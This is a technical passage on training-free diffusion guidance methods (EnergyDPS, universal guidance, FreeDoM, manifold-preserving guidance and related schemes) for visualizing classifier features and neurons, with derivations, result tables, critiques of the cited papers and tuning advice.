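$$\beta\,\big[(A-B)\cdot\nabla s(\hat{x}_0)\big]\;\nabla_{x_t}\, p .$$

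The bracket contains the slope of the score at the double exposure, which need not depend on the scores of the two real photographs. If the score rises evenly from $B$ to $A$, the slope is 4 and the push is about twice as strong as it should be. If the classifier responds to neither of the faint heads, the slope can be zero and the step gets no guidance. A negative slope would push towards the wrong dog. When both photographs score 4, the exact correction is zero because neither is preferable, but EnergyDPS still pushes in whichever direction raises the score at the double exposure.

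An expansion in $\beta$ separates two sources of error:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}[s(x_0) \mid x_t] + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}[s(x_0) \mid x_t] + \dots$$

EnergyDPS drops every term after the leading one, but this has little effect when guidance is weak. In the example with the evenly rising score, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes the two corrections $0.395\,\nabla p$ and $0.400\,\nabla p$. EnergyDPS also replaces the average score of the candidates with the score of their average. This second approximation is accurate only if the score is nearly linear across the candidates, and lowering $\beta$ does not fix the error when it isn't.

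Both errors are largest early in sampling, when the sampler decides the layout, and shrink later, when $x_t$ nearly determines the final image. Ambiguity about the final image is normal, since image priors may contain several well-separated modes, as *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (2025) points out. That paper lists DPS among the methods that approximate the measurement term, and proposes an ensemble sampler to avoid such approximations.

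In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues prove that reverse sampling with the *exact* correction, started from the noised tilted distribution, ends in the tilted distribution. Their main text states that the appendix proves EnergyDPS itself to be a faithful sampler of the tilted distribution under mild conditions. In the appendix, however, they call the result an ideal statement, concede that the exact correction is intractable, and describe EnergyDPS as a plug-in approximation to it. The theorem gives no bound on the averaging error, and taking more and smaller steps would not remove that error.

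Contrastive energy prediction, a known alternative, trains an additional network for each score to predict the exact correction from noisy images. Zhou and colleagues reject it because they want to visualize thousands of features. Giving up the exact correction seems reasonable for exploratory work.

They also tried EnergyDPS on the two-dimensional prior with four modes, where a formula can replace the denoiser. At matched average scores, its samples stayed closer to the prior than those from retrieval or regularized optimization. But regularized optimization was a weak baseline, because its regularizer just rewarded a high vertical coordinate, which is unrelated to the four modes. The comparison also measured distance to the prior, while the averaging error concerns distance to the *tilted* distribution. That distance would be more useful to report, and easy to compute in two dimensions.

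### Results on DINOv3 features

The main experiment used a middle layer of a convolutional DINOv3 model. Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder on a million ImageNet images until it explained 85% of the variance in the layer's activations, then picked 100 features at random from those with high activations. The diffusion prior was an unconditional ImageNet model at 256 pixels. They compared their method with MACO, which optimizes phase, and DiffExplainer, which optimizes prompts.

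They measured image quality with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic metrics that rate an image without comparing it to an original. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

The activations are close enough for a rough comparison, and EnergyDPS has a clear lead on QualiCLIP. On NRQM, the paper's text doesn't match its table. Zhou and colleagues write that EnergyDPS is comparable to MACO and higher than prompt-guided generation, but in the table it is far above MACO and practically level with DiffExplainer.

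EnergyDPS's lead over MACO also depends on the layer. At layer 5, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on QualiCLIP against 0.444 for MACO. At layer 25 their QualiCLIP scores were almost identical (0.428 and 0.427), although EnergyDPS kept a large advantage on NRQM (7.87 against 4.46). The two features that Zhou and colleagues tabulate individually are better than typical, with QualiCLIP scores above 0.70 and NRQM scores above 8.6, so the average over 100 features is a more realistic guide.

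These metrics rate how good an image looks, and a diffusion model produces good-looking images whatever the classifier does. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 face photographs, the QualiCLIP score fell to 0.479, still above MACO's, and the NRQM score barely changed, at 6.74. These drops are small given that a prior that produces only faces is a poor choice for explaining wing-like or mesh-like features.

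The rating study is better evidence because its raters, four people and two language models, had to describe the concept the images shared. They looked at four images for one feature, without being given the method's name, and also scored the concept's clarity from 1 to 4.

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
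| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters rated EnergyDPS highest, but its margin over MACO varied considerably between them. It was 0.13 points for the first rater and 2.55 for the third.

The main text gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. Averaging the four people's scores above gives 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. The published averages almost exactly match those of the first three people, so they seem to exclude the fourth. EnergyDPS scores highest either way, but including the fourth person moves MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

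Zhou and colleagues also compared the raters' written descriptions by measuring the spread of their text embeddings from CLIP, a model that maps images and text to a common space. The descriptions varied slightly less for EnergyDPS (0.251) than for DiffExplainer (0.264) or MACO (0.292). The raters did not have to predict which new photographs would activate the feature, so a clear concept that they agreed on could still be wrong.

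The choice of unit matters about as much as the choice of method. In a pilot with EnergyDPS, GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 2.90 to 100 random transcoder features and 2.24 to 100 random neurons. 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, the threshold for success. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to superposition, where one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Four images generated for a single neuron are therefore likely to have no obvious common theme, even when the sampler works properly.

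### An earlier version for neurons in the visual cortex

Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues had used almost the same method three years earlier, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), to search for images that strongly excite single neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area of the macaque brain. Searching on a live animal is slow, so researchers fit a network that predicts each neuron's response to an image, then optimize the image to increase the predicted response.

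Training a classifier for noisy images would have been especially laborious here, because it would have required showing noisy images to the animals and recording their responses. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues therefore scored the predicted clean image. They used the 256-pixel ImageNet model of Dhariwal and Nichol, averaged the colour channels of its output to gray, and shrank the result to the 100 by 100 pixels that the response models take. Gradients passed through the whole chain.

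Their update changes the noise estimate and leaves the form of the sampling step alone:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} E(\hat{x}_0).$$

Sampling removes the estimated noise, so this update moves the image towards lower energy $E$. The paper sets $E$ to the neuron's predicted response, which would lower the response if taken literally. Setting $E = -s$ would raise it instead.

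This step is the same as in EnergyDPS except for the size of the push. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues rescale the gradient to length 1 at every step and keep $\lambda$ constant. This makes the strength independent of the units of the score, so one setting is easier to reuse across neurons, but an uninformative gradient gets the same weight as a good one, even if it is tiny. They chose $\lambda = 10$ with 100 sampling steps for one response model and $\lambda = 5$ with 50 steps for the other. A noise image of this size has a length of about 443, so even the larger setting changes the noise estimate by only about 2% per step, but the pushes add up because they point in similar directions.

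Of the two response models, the Gaussian model uses features from a ResNet50 trained to classify images and reads them at a fixed position for each neuron. The attention model uses a small network trained on the neural recordings themselves, and it can shift the position from image to image. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues generated images for 90 neurons using one group of networks, then measured the predicted response on a separate group with either the same or the other architecture. Their baseline was 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on pixels, with a blurred gradient.

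| Generated on | Evaluated on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Gaussian model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian model | Attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Attention model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Gaussian model | 4.42 | 5.50 |

Guided diffusion gave higher responses in all four cases, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the top row. When images were tested on a different architecture from the one they were made on, the gain was 19% in one direction and 24% in the other. An image that exploits quirks of one network should lose its effect on a different one, so these gains suggest that the diffusion prior makes images exploit such quirks less. They still do so considerably, since images made on the attention model reached 5.50 on the Gaussian model, less than half of the 11.76 that the Gaussian model's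 own images reached.

These responses all come from models, so the table doesn't test whether the images drive real neurons at least as well as those from gradient ascent, as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect. Transfer also means something different in the two fields. A neuroscientist is studying the neuron and wants to discard the response model's quirks, whereas someone explaining a classifier may want to see its quirks, and a prior that hides them makes the explanation less complete. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues cite earlier warnings that added priors can obscure a model's biases.

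Some differences between the two networks remained even with the prior. Images for the attention model were concentrated in a smaller area, with an average width of 49.6, compared with 55.4 for the Gaussian model.

The method was also faster than gradient ascent, taking 46 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card compared with 219 seconds. Much of this speedup must come from running 50 or 100 sampling steps instead of 1,000 pixel updates, so it may not hold with a longer sampling schedule. Speed matters a great deal in work with live animals, because recordings from a single neuron are hard to keep stable. Optimizing the images for an earlier V4 study took about 1.25 years of computing on one card, and Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that guided diffusion would take about 0.25 years.

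### Guidance that is too weak, too strong, too early or too late

Weak guidance is easy to overlook because the sampler still returns images that look like good photographs. Their activation is low, but a viewer can find a theme in four of them by chance. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues varied $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between natural appearance and activation, from 1 to 10 for 150 neurons, and the predicted response rose with $\lambda$. If guided samples activate the unit about as much as unguided ones, the images don't show what the unit responds to, and the guidance needs to be stronger.

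Strong guidance instead drives the activation past the target while the image drifts away from the prior, as Zhou and colleagues showed by measuring realism. Repeated textures are one symptom. The errors probably also compound from step to step. After a large guidance update, the image no longer looks like a photograph plus the expected amount of noise. The denoiser was never trained on such inputs, so its next prediction is worse, and the next gradient is computed from that prediction. If so, lowering the strength or spreading it over more steps should help.

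The sampler can also raise the score by increasing contrast without changing the image's content, since many units respond more strongly to the same pattern at higher contrast. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues set every image to the same overall magnitude before comparing responses, and this precaution is worth taking for classifier units too.

Some failures persist even at moderate guidance strength. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that guidance from networks trained on clean images is more prone to adversarial gradients than classifier guidance and converges more slowly. Because convergence is slower, a short sampling schedule may end before the activation reaches its target, and compensating with a larger $\beta$ brings back the artifacts of strong guidance.

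The gradient can change different parts of the image depending on when it is applied during sampling. In image reconstruction, *Enhancing Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems by Integrating Crafted Measurements* (2024) found that DPS recovers low frequencies (the broad layout) first and fine detail in the late stages. The consequences for visualization are inferred from this order and from the averaging error, since the reconstruction examples involved no classifier units.

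In the earliest steps, $\hat{x}_0$ is little more than a blur, and guidance affects the image's layout. The classifier's score for a blur may depend mostly on colour and brightness, so strong guidance can commit the image to, say, a green background before any object exists. Later steps then have to build something plausible on top of that background. Samples from different seeds that share a colour cast but no object would suggest this problem.

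If guidance starts late, the layout is already fixed and probably unrelated to the unit, so the gradient can raise the activation mainly by altering texture. The result would typically be an unrelated scene, such as a street or a kitchen, with the unit's preferred pattern on fur, foliage or walls. Strong guidance in the last few steps is also risky because hardly any denoising remains to clean up what it adds.

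To find a workable range of steps for guiding a particular unit, one can sample three times from the same starting noise, restricting guidance to the first, middle or final third of the steps. Adjusting $\beta$ so that all three runs reach the same activation makes the images comparable. Logging $s(\hat{x}_0)$ during sampling and the score of the finished image also helps. If the score is high midway and collapses by the end, the classifier was probably responding to a blend that the sampler later resolved into something else.

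## Universal guidance and other schemes that repeat the correction

In a single guided pass, the classifier's gradient changes the image once per noise level. If these changes are too small, the finished image barely activates the unit, but raising the guidance strength soon distorts the image. Universal guidance can also take extra gradient steps directly on the predicted clean image and repeat each sampling step.

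### One step of universal guidance

Bansal and colleagues wrote the method for any differentiable loss on a network's output. For a unit, the loss is simply $-s(x)$. At each noise level $t$, the algorithm makes $k$ passes through these steps:

1. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ and compute the predicted clean image $\hat{x}_0$.
2. Correct the noise estimate with the gradient of $s(\hat{x}_0)$ (forward guidance).
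3. If $m > 0$, take $m$ gradient steps on $\hat{x}_0$ itself and convert the change into a further correction of the noise estimate (backward guidance).
4. Take the sampler's ordinary step with the corrected estimate, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
5. If passes remain, add noise to $x_{t-1}$ to return to level $t$, and start again (recurrence).

The names "forward" and "backward" allude to two methods for solving differential equations and have nothing to do with the passes of a network.

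Forward guidance uses the formula

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w_t\,\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0), \qquad w_t = w\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}.$$

This is classifier guidance with the score computed on the predicted clean image. Bansal and colleagues found that the resulting images were realistic but sometimes matched the objective poorly. Raising $w$ didn't work well as a fix, because it pushed the image out of the range of natural images faster than the denoiser could bring it back.

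Backward guidance addresses the poor match. It starts from $\Delta = 0$ and repeats

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \eta\,\nabla_{\Delta}\, s(\hat{x}_0 + \Delta)$$

$m$ times. The sampler needs a noise estimate, so we ask which noise would explain the same $x_t$ if the clean image were $\hat{x}_0 + \Delta$. Solving $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(\hat{x}_0 + \Delta) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon$ gives

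$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\;\Delta .$$

The algorithm subtracts the same last term from the forward-guided estimate, so the two corrections add together. In the original formulation, $\Delta$ is chosen to minimize the loss. When the objective is an activation, only $m$ and $\eta$ determine how large $\Delta$ becomes, unless a cap on the score stops the ascent, as in EnergyDPS.

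Even with both kinds of guidance, Bansal and colleagues often got images with artifacts, and lowering $w$ did not reliably remove them. Recurrence is their repair:

$$x_t' = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;\epsilon' ,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The two factors give $x_t'$ the right amount of noise for level $t$. The noise already in $x_{t-1}$ has variance $1-\alpha_{t-1}$, scaling reduces it to $\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1} - \alpha_t$, and the fresh noise brings the total back to $1-\alpha_t$.

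### Why backward guidance can spoil an image and recurrence can rescue it

The gradient in forward guidance passes back through the denoiser, which filters out changes that no plausible photograph would contain. Backward guidance doesn't differentiate through the denoiser, so its $m$ steps are ordinary activation maximization on pixels. They start from a blurry photograph instead of random noise, but they can find the same meaningless patterns as activation maximization from noise.

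Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an ablation in *TFG*, a framework that includes universal guidance as a special case, to measure how much it helps to take the gradient through the denoiser. They generated images for the ten classes of CIFAR10, a dataset of very small photographs. With the gradient taken through the denoiser (forward guidance), a second classifier recognized the intended class in 65.8% of the images. With the gradient taken directly on $\hat{x}_0$ (backward guidance), it recognized 36.2%, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) was also worse, at 101 against 90.6. So backward guidance is a poor replacement for forward guidance on class labels, though it may still help as a supplement.

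The conversion into a noise estimate also limits the damage. In a deterministic DDIM step, $\Delta$ raises the clean-image part of $x_{t-1}$ but lowers the noise part, and the two changes mostly cancel. What remains is

$$\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t\,(1-\alpha_{t-1})}{\alpha_{t-1}\,(1-\alpha_t)}}\right)\Delta .$$

On a common thousand-step schedule sampled in 100 steps, the bracket is about 0.05 when $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and about a third when $\alpha_t = 0.99$. In the last step, $\alpha_{t-1} = 1$, so the bracket is 1 and all of $\Delta$ is added to the finished image with no denoising afterwards. Recurrence can't help there, because the last pass ends with the same addition. Switching backward guidance off for the last few steps is therefore safer.

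At earlier steps, recurrence adds fresh noise that covers part of what guidance added, and the denoiser then rebuilds the image at a noise level it was trained on. A faint pixel pattern tends to disappear, while a large shape that fits the rest of the scene survives. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as Langevin dynamics, meaning gradient steps with noise added after each one. This is close to the noisy pixel update that Nguyen and colleagues gave for activation maximization.

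The effect of a single repeat depends on the length of the sampling schedule. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, going back one step replaces about 5% of the image's variance with new noise in a 100-step run, but about 0.5% in a 1,000-step run. A value of $k$ that works for the 100-step schedule may therefore do very little for the 1,000-step one.

Recurrence also strengthens guidance, because every pass applies the gradient again. Ye and colleagues found that image quality improves and then declines as the number of passes grows, with a worse FID at around ten. They attribute this to each pass removing some of the error from earlier steps but adding new guidance errors.

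### What the original experiments showed

Bansal and colleagues tested universal guidance on Stable Diffusion and on Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional ImageNet model, with several off-the-shelf networks. The settings below are mainly of historical interest.

| Guiding network | Diffusion model | $w$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, matching a text | Stable Diffusion | 10 | 8 |
| CLIP, matching a style image | Stable Diffusion | 6 | 6 |
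| Segmentation network | Stable Diffusion | 400 | 10 |
| Face recognition network | Stable Diffusion | 20,000 | 2 |
| Object detector | Stable Diffusion | 100 | 3 |
| CLIP, matching a text | ImageNet model | 2 to 5 | 5 to 10 |
| Object detector | ImageNet model | 100 | 3 |

The strengths span four orders of magnitude, mostly because the losses have different units. None of these strengths is a sensible default for a logit or a feature activation.

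The object detector comes closest to a class score, since part of its loss concerns the category of each region. On Stable Diffusion, forward guidance alone put the right objects in the right places, but the text prompt already named those objects, so the detector mostly had to arrange them. On the ImageNet model, the detector was the only source of content, and forward guidance alone produced realistic images with wrong categories and positions. Adding backward guidance corrected both. Visualizing a unit with an unconditional model or an empty prompt resembles this harder case. The evidence is example images without measurements, so we can't tell from it how often backward guidance helps.

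The only experiment with a class label used the original classifier guidance with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier, so the paper does not test universal guidance on the class output of an ordinary classifier.

### FreeDoM repeats only the middle steps

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeDoM*, use the same guided step as EnergyDPS, with a step size $\rho_t$. They also use recurrence, which they call time travel, but the number of passes $r_t$ depends on the noise level:

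$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t z + \rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0), \qquad \text{repeated } r_t \text{ times, with } r_t > 1 \text{ only in the middle of sampling.}$$

They divide sampling into three stages. In the first stage, $\hat{x}_0$ is so blurred that repeated guidance can hardly produce anything sensible. Most of the recognizable content forms in the middle stage, and the image changes very little in the last. Repeating the guidance in the first and last stages took extra time but made almost no difference to the result. The boundaries of the middle stage have to be found by experiment for each diffusion model.

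The need for repeats depended on the breadth of the prior. With a model of faces, 100 sampling steps without repeats met the objective well. With the ImageNet model, guidance towards the text "orange" often produced images that had little to do with the text, and repeating steps fixed this. Yu and colleagues suggest that a broad prior gives the denoiser more directions in which to drift away from the guidance. Most unit visualization uses a broad prior, so the ImageNet result is the relevant one.

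Yu and colleagues report about 84 seconds for a 512-pixel image in a chosen style, against about 40 minutes for universal guidance on the same type of graphics card. Selective repetition cannot account for all of this nearly thirtyfold difference. If the universal guidance run used the six passes per step that Bansal and colleagues chose for style, removing every repeat would make it at most six times faster, so the rest must come from other settings. Their method also matched the style better, but Yu and colleagues took the competing images from the universal guidance paper.

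FreeDoM reports that its method controlled fine structure poorly when the prior was broad, for example when the objective was to match an edge map, and that repeating the correction did not solve the problem. A unit in an early layer that responds to a precise arrangement of thin lines might be just as hard to visualize this way.

### Manifold-preserving guidance skips the denoiser's gradient

He and colleagues take the opposite approach to cost and remove the backward pass through the denoiser altogether. Their step first improves the predicted clean image and then mixes the original noise estimate back in:

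$$\hat{x}_0' = \hat{x}_0 + c_t\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} s(\hat{x}_0), \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

This looks like backward guidance with $m = 1$, but the noise estimate stays the same, so nothing cancels the change. In the 100-step example above, the same $\Delta$ at $\alpha_t = 0.5$ moves the next image about twenty times as far as it would in universal guidance, so step sizes tuned for one method will not suit the other.

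The name refers to the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. He and colleagues prove that the step keeps the noisy image near the right surface for its noise level if the denoiser is perfect, the surface is flat, and the gradient points along it. An ordinary classifier's gradient generally breaks the last condition, because part of it points off the surface.

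They therefore propose passing the gradient through an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and reconstructs it. One variant replaces $s(\hat{x}_0)$ with $s(D(E(\hat{x}_0)))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. Another encodes $\hat{x}_0$, takes the gradient step on the compressed version and decodes the result. A latent diffusion model already works on compressed images, so the gradient step applies directly to the predicted clean latent. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) relies on the same argument to steer latent diffusion models. Real autoencoders are imperfect, though, and a decoder that can produce fine texture can also produce texture that misleads a classifier.

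He and colleagues tested the variants on faces that had to resemble a reference photograph. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Identity loss | Kernel Inception distance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1.391 | 0.0442 | 3.41 |
| FreeDoM | 0.569 | 0.0452 | 10.65 |
| Direct gradient on $\hat{x}_0$ | 0.516 | 0.0473 | 5.82 |
| Gradient through the autoencoder | 0.531 | 0.0467 | 7.78 |
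| Gradient step on the encoded image | 0.579 | 0.0445 | 6.93 |

The direct gradient matched the reference best and was nearly twice as fast as FreeDoM, but its images were the least realistic. Moving the step into the autoencoder's latent space recovered most of the realism but matched the reference less closely. Across their experiments, He and colleagues report speedups of up to 3.8 times for the same number of sampling steps. They also found that the guided faces kept the overall geometry of the unguided ones. That suits face editing but could be a drawback when visualizing a unit. For example, if the unguided sample is a street and the unit responds to dogs, the sampler has to change the whole scene.

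### A search over all the settings

Ye and colleagues combine these methods in one algorithm. In the notation used here, where $a_t = \alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$, its step is

$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}\tilde{s}(\hat{x}_0) + \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ comes from several gradient steps of size $\mu_t$ on the predicted clean image. The whole step can repeat as in recurrence. The tilde marks a score smoothed by adding small random noise to $\hat{x}_0$ before the classifier sees it. Setting $\mu_t = 0$ and switching off smoothing and repeats gives DPS. Allowing repeats again gives FreeDoM, and setting $\rho_t = 0$ without smoothing or repeats gives the manifold-preserving step.

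Their benchmark includes the most direct test of these methods on class outputs. Ordinary classifiers guided the samplers, and another classifier judged whether each image showed the intended class. The ImageNet results cover only four classes.

| Method | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 FID | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 50.1% | 172 | 38.8% | 193 |
| FreeDoM | 34.8% | 135 | 19.7% | 200 |
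| Manifold-preserving | 38.0% | 88.3 | 6.8% | 239 |
| Universal guidance | 45.9% | 94.2 | 25.5% | 205 |
| Unified framework | 52.0% | 91.7 | 40.9% | 176 |

The table's scores are a weak basis for ranking the methods. Every method ran without repeats, which makes FreeDoM and DPS the same algorithm according to Ye and colleagues' theorem, yet DPS scored 19 points higher on ImageNet. The gap can only come from the step sizes and implementation details, some of which Ye and colleagues copied from the original papers. Universal guidance also includes DPS as a special case, so it should have scored at least as well after a thorough search of its settings. The manifold-preserving method ran without its autoencoder, which may explain part of its very low ImageNet score.

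The average relative gain over the best earlier method was 8.5% across the benchmark's sixteen tasks. (The paper's text also gives 7.4%, which matches the average without the two audio tasks.) On ImageNet classes, the result improved from 38.8% to 40.9%.

Recurrence raised accuracy far more than the unified framework did over the best earlier method:

| Passes per step | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 FID | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet FID |
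|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 91.7 | 40.9% | 177 |
| 2 | 66.8% | 88.7 | 52.3% | 163 |
| 4 | 77.1% | 73.9 | 59.8% | 165 |

For comparison, guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images reached 85% on CIFAR10. Recurrence therefore closed most of the gap between an ordinary classifier and one trained on noisy images, at least on small images. On a harder test with bird species, accuracy was only 2.24% even after four passes.

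Smoothing needed only one noisy copy per gradient, which worked as well as four. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) omits smoothing on the grounds that recurrence already averages the gradient over fresh noise. This simplification is reasonable when $k$ is above 1, although results on crystal structures are weak evidence about image classifiers.

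Ye and colleagues compared guidance strengths that rose, stayed constant or fell during sampling, and the rising schedule did best for both kinds of gradient. The falling schedule, proportional to $1-a_t$, did worst, even though it is close to what the exact formula for the tilted distribution requires. FreeDoM also favours late steps, since most of its weights are proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, as Shen and colleagues point out. Favouring late steps probably helps because the early gradient comes from a blurry average and should get less weight than the formula gives it.

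### High accuracy can hide damaged images

*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) criticizes tuning guidance by classifier accuracy. Strong guidance can produce collapsed or distorted images that a classifier still labels correctly, so tuning for the highest accuracy may favor those images. Of the 17 method papers Lee and Lee surveyed, only two reported a metric that could reveal the problem. Ye and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy. Using a separate classifier to judge the images reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

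As a remedy, Lee and Lee use FID to compare the guided images for a class with real photographs of that class. They guided diffusion models towards 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. At a matched accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID was 38.1 for a model that predicts noise and 32.9 for one that predicts the clean image directly. The second model doesn't need to convert noise to an image, a step that greatly amplifies errors early in sampling.

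The two models also differ in size and architecture, and only the noise-predicting one works on compressed images. Lee and Lee removed these differences in a toy experiment by training identical small networks on points along two crossing lines in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93.3% of the samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 0.5% when it predicted noise. This supports their explanation, but all of these tests used single-pass guidance. Recurrence might narrow the gap for the noise-predicting models that most people have.

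Lee and Lee also argue that guidance must begin in the earliest steps to be effective. This is compatible with the rising schedule that Ye and colleagues preferred, which favors late steps but still gives the early ones some weight, so their preference is not a reason to skip the early steps.

### Tuning strength, repeats and backward steps for a unit

Researchers have used these extended methods to generate images, and in some cases molecules, crystals or sounds, with a requested property. Both Ye and colleagues and Lee and Lee raise class outputs of ordinary classifiers, but they test whether the sampler produces the requested class, not what the classifier has learned. Bansal, Yu, He and their colleagues include no neurons or channels in their experiments. Zhou and colleagues and Pierzchlewicz and colleagues do visualize units, but with a single guided pass per step and without backward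 guidance or recurrence. Settings for applying the extended methods to a hidden unit are therefore extrapolated from other objectives.

A sensible starting point is $k = 1$ and $m = 0$, with the starting noise and the target activation fixed throughout. The strength is the first setting to tune. Ye and colleagues start their search with values so small that the images are practically unguided, then double them. The same search works here and ends when the activation reaches its target or the images begin to break down.

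The next parameter to tune is $k$, the number of passes, which is set to 2 and then 4 in the middle of sampling. Each extra pass also strengthens guidance, so $w$ must be lowered until the activation matches that of the previous run. Ye and colleagues found that four passes were enough for nearly the best quality.

Backward guidance is best tried last, because it bypasses the denoiser's filter, and only if the activation stays below the target at every strength that leaves the image intact. One small gradient step is a cautious start. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the benefit of adding steps levelled off by about four.

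| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $w$ | Good photographs with hardly more activation than unguided ones | Harsh colours, repeated textures, broken objects |
| Passes $k$ | The unit's pattern looks pasted onto an unrelated scene | Activation climbs with each added pass but the image gets no cleaner |
| Backward steps $m$ | Realistic objects of the wrong kind, and activation that stalls | Fine grain or small patches that raise the score without forming an object |

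The signs for low $k$ and low $m$ resemble failures in Bansal and colleagues' examples. The signs for high $k$ and high $m$ follow mainly from how the steps work and need checking on the unit being visualized.

Logging two scores helps in choosing $m$: $s(\hat{x}_0 + \Delta)$ after the backward steps, and $s(\hat{x}_0)$ at the start of the next pass. The second is normally somewhat lower, since only part of $\Delta$ enters the next image. If the first score keeps rising with $m$ while the second stays flat, the extra steps are probably adding patterns that the denoiser removes, and $m$ should go back down.

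## Misleading gradients from ordinary classifiers, and how to steady them

Tuning the guidance strength, repeats and backward steps helps little if the classifier's gradient points towards a change that nobody can see. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) started from a photograph of a ladybug and guided a diffusion model towards "weevil" with an ordinary Swin transformer, which scored the predicted clean image. The probability of "weevil" reached 0.99, but the picture hardly changed. Their method penalizes distance from the original photograph, which favours small changes, but guidance from a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations still produced a realistic weevil.

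Swin's gradient here was adversarial because it raised the score through changes with no visible meaning. The backward pass through the denoiser should filter out patterns that photographs never contain, but a trained denoiser does this imperfectly, and the small changes that get through add up over many steps.

### What training on noise does to a classifier

Shen and colleagues explain the problem in terms of smoothness. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $Ld$. When $L$ is large, tiny changes to an image can change the score a lot.

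Take a loss $\ell$ with values between 0 and $C$, and average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of this average $\hat\ell$ is

$$\nabla \hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $\ell$, so the gradient stays bounded however jagged $\ell$ is. Its length is at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. With $\sigma = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, the bound is about $0.8C$ when $\alpha_t = 0.01$ and $8C$ when $\alpha_t = 0.99$, so the smoothing is strong early in sampling and weak near the end. A similar bound, $2C/\sigma^2$, limits how fast the gradient itself can change. (The paper prints $2C/\sigma$, which has the wrong scaling for a second derivative.)

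A classifier trained only on clean images has no such bound. But the theorem does not give a full comparison, because the usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit $C$, and a classifier trained on noisy images is a separate network, not an exact average of the clean one.

Shen and colleagues tested the gradients directly by running 1,000 gradient steps from random backgrounds without a diffusion model. For "cock" and "goldfinch", the accumulated gradients of a noise-trained classifier resembled the birds, while those of an ordinary ResNet-50 were unrecognizable. The comparison is visual and covers only two classes. It also leaves out the denoiser's filtering, so it probably exaggerates the difference in guided sampling.

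They also plotted the loss while a ResNet-50 guided samples towards "indigo bird". The loss swung up and down early on and then fell quickly, even in a run that failed to produce a convincing bird, so a low final loss doesn't show that a run succeeded.

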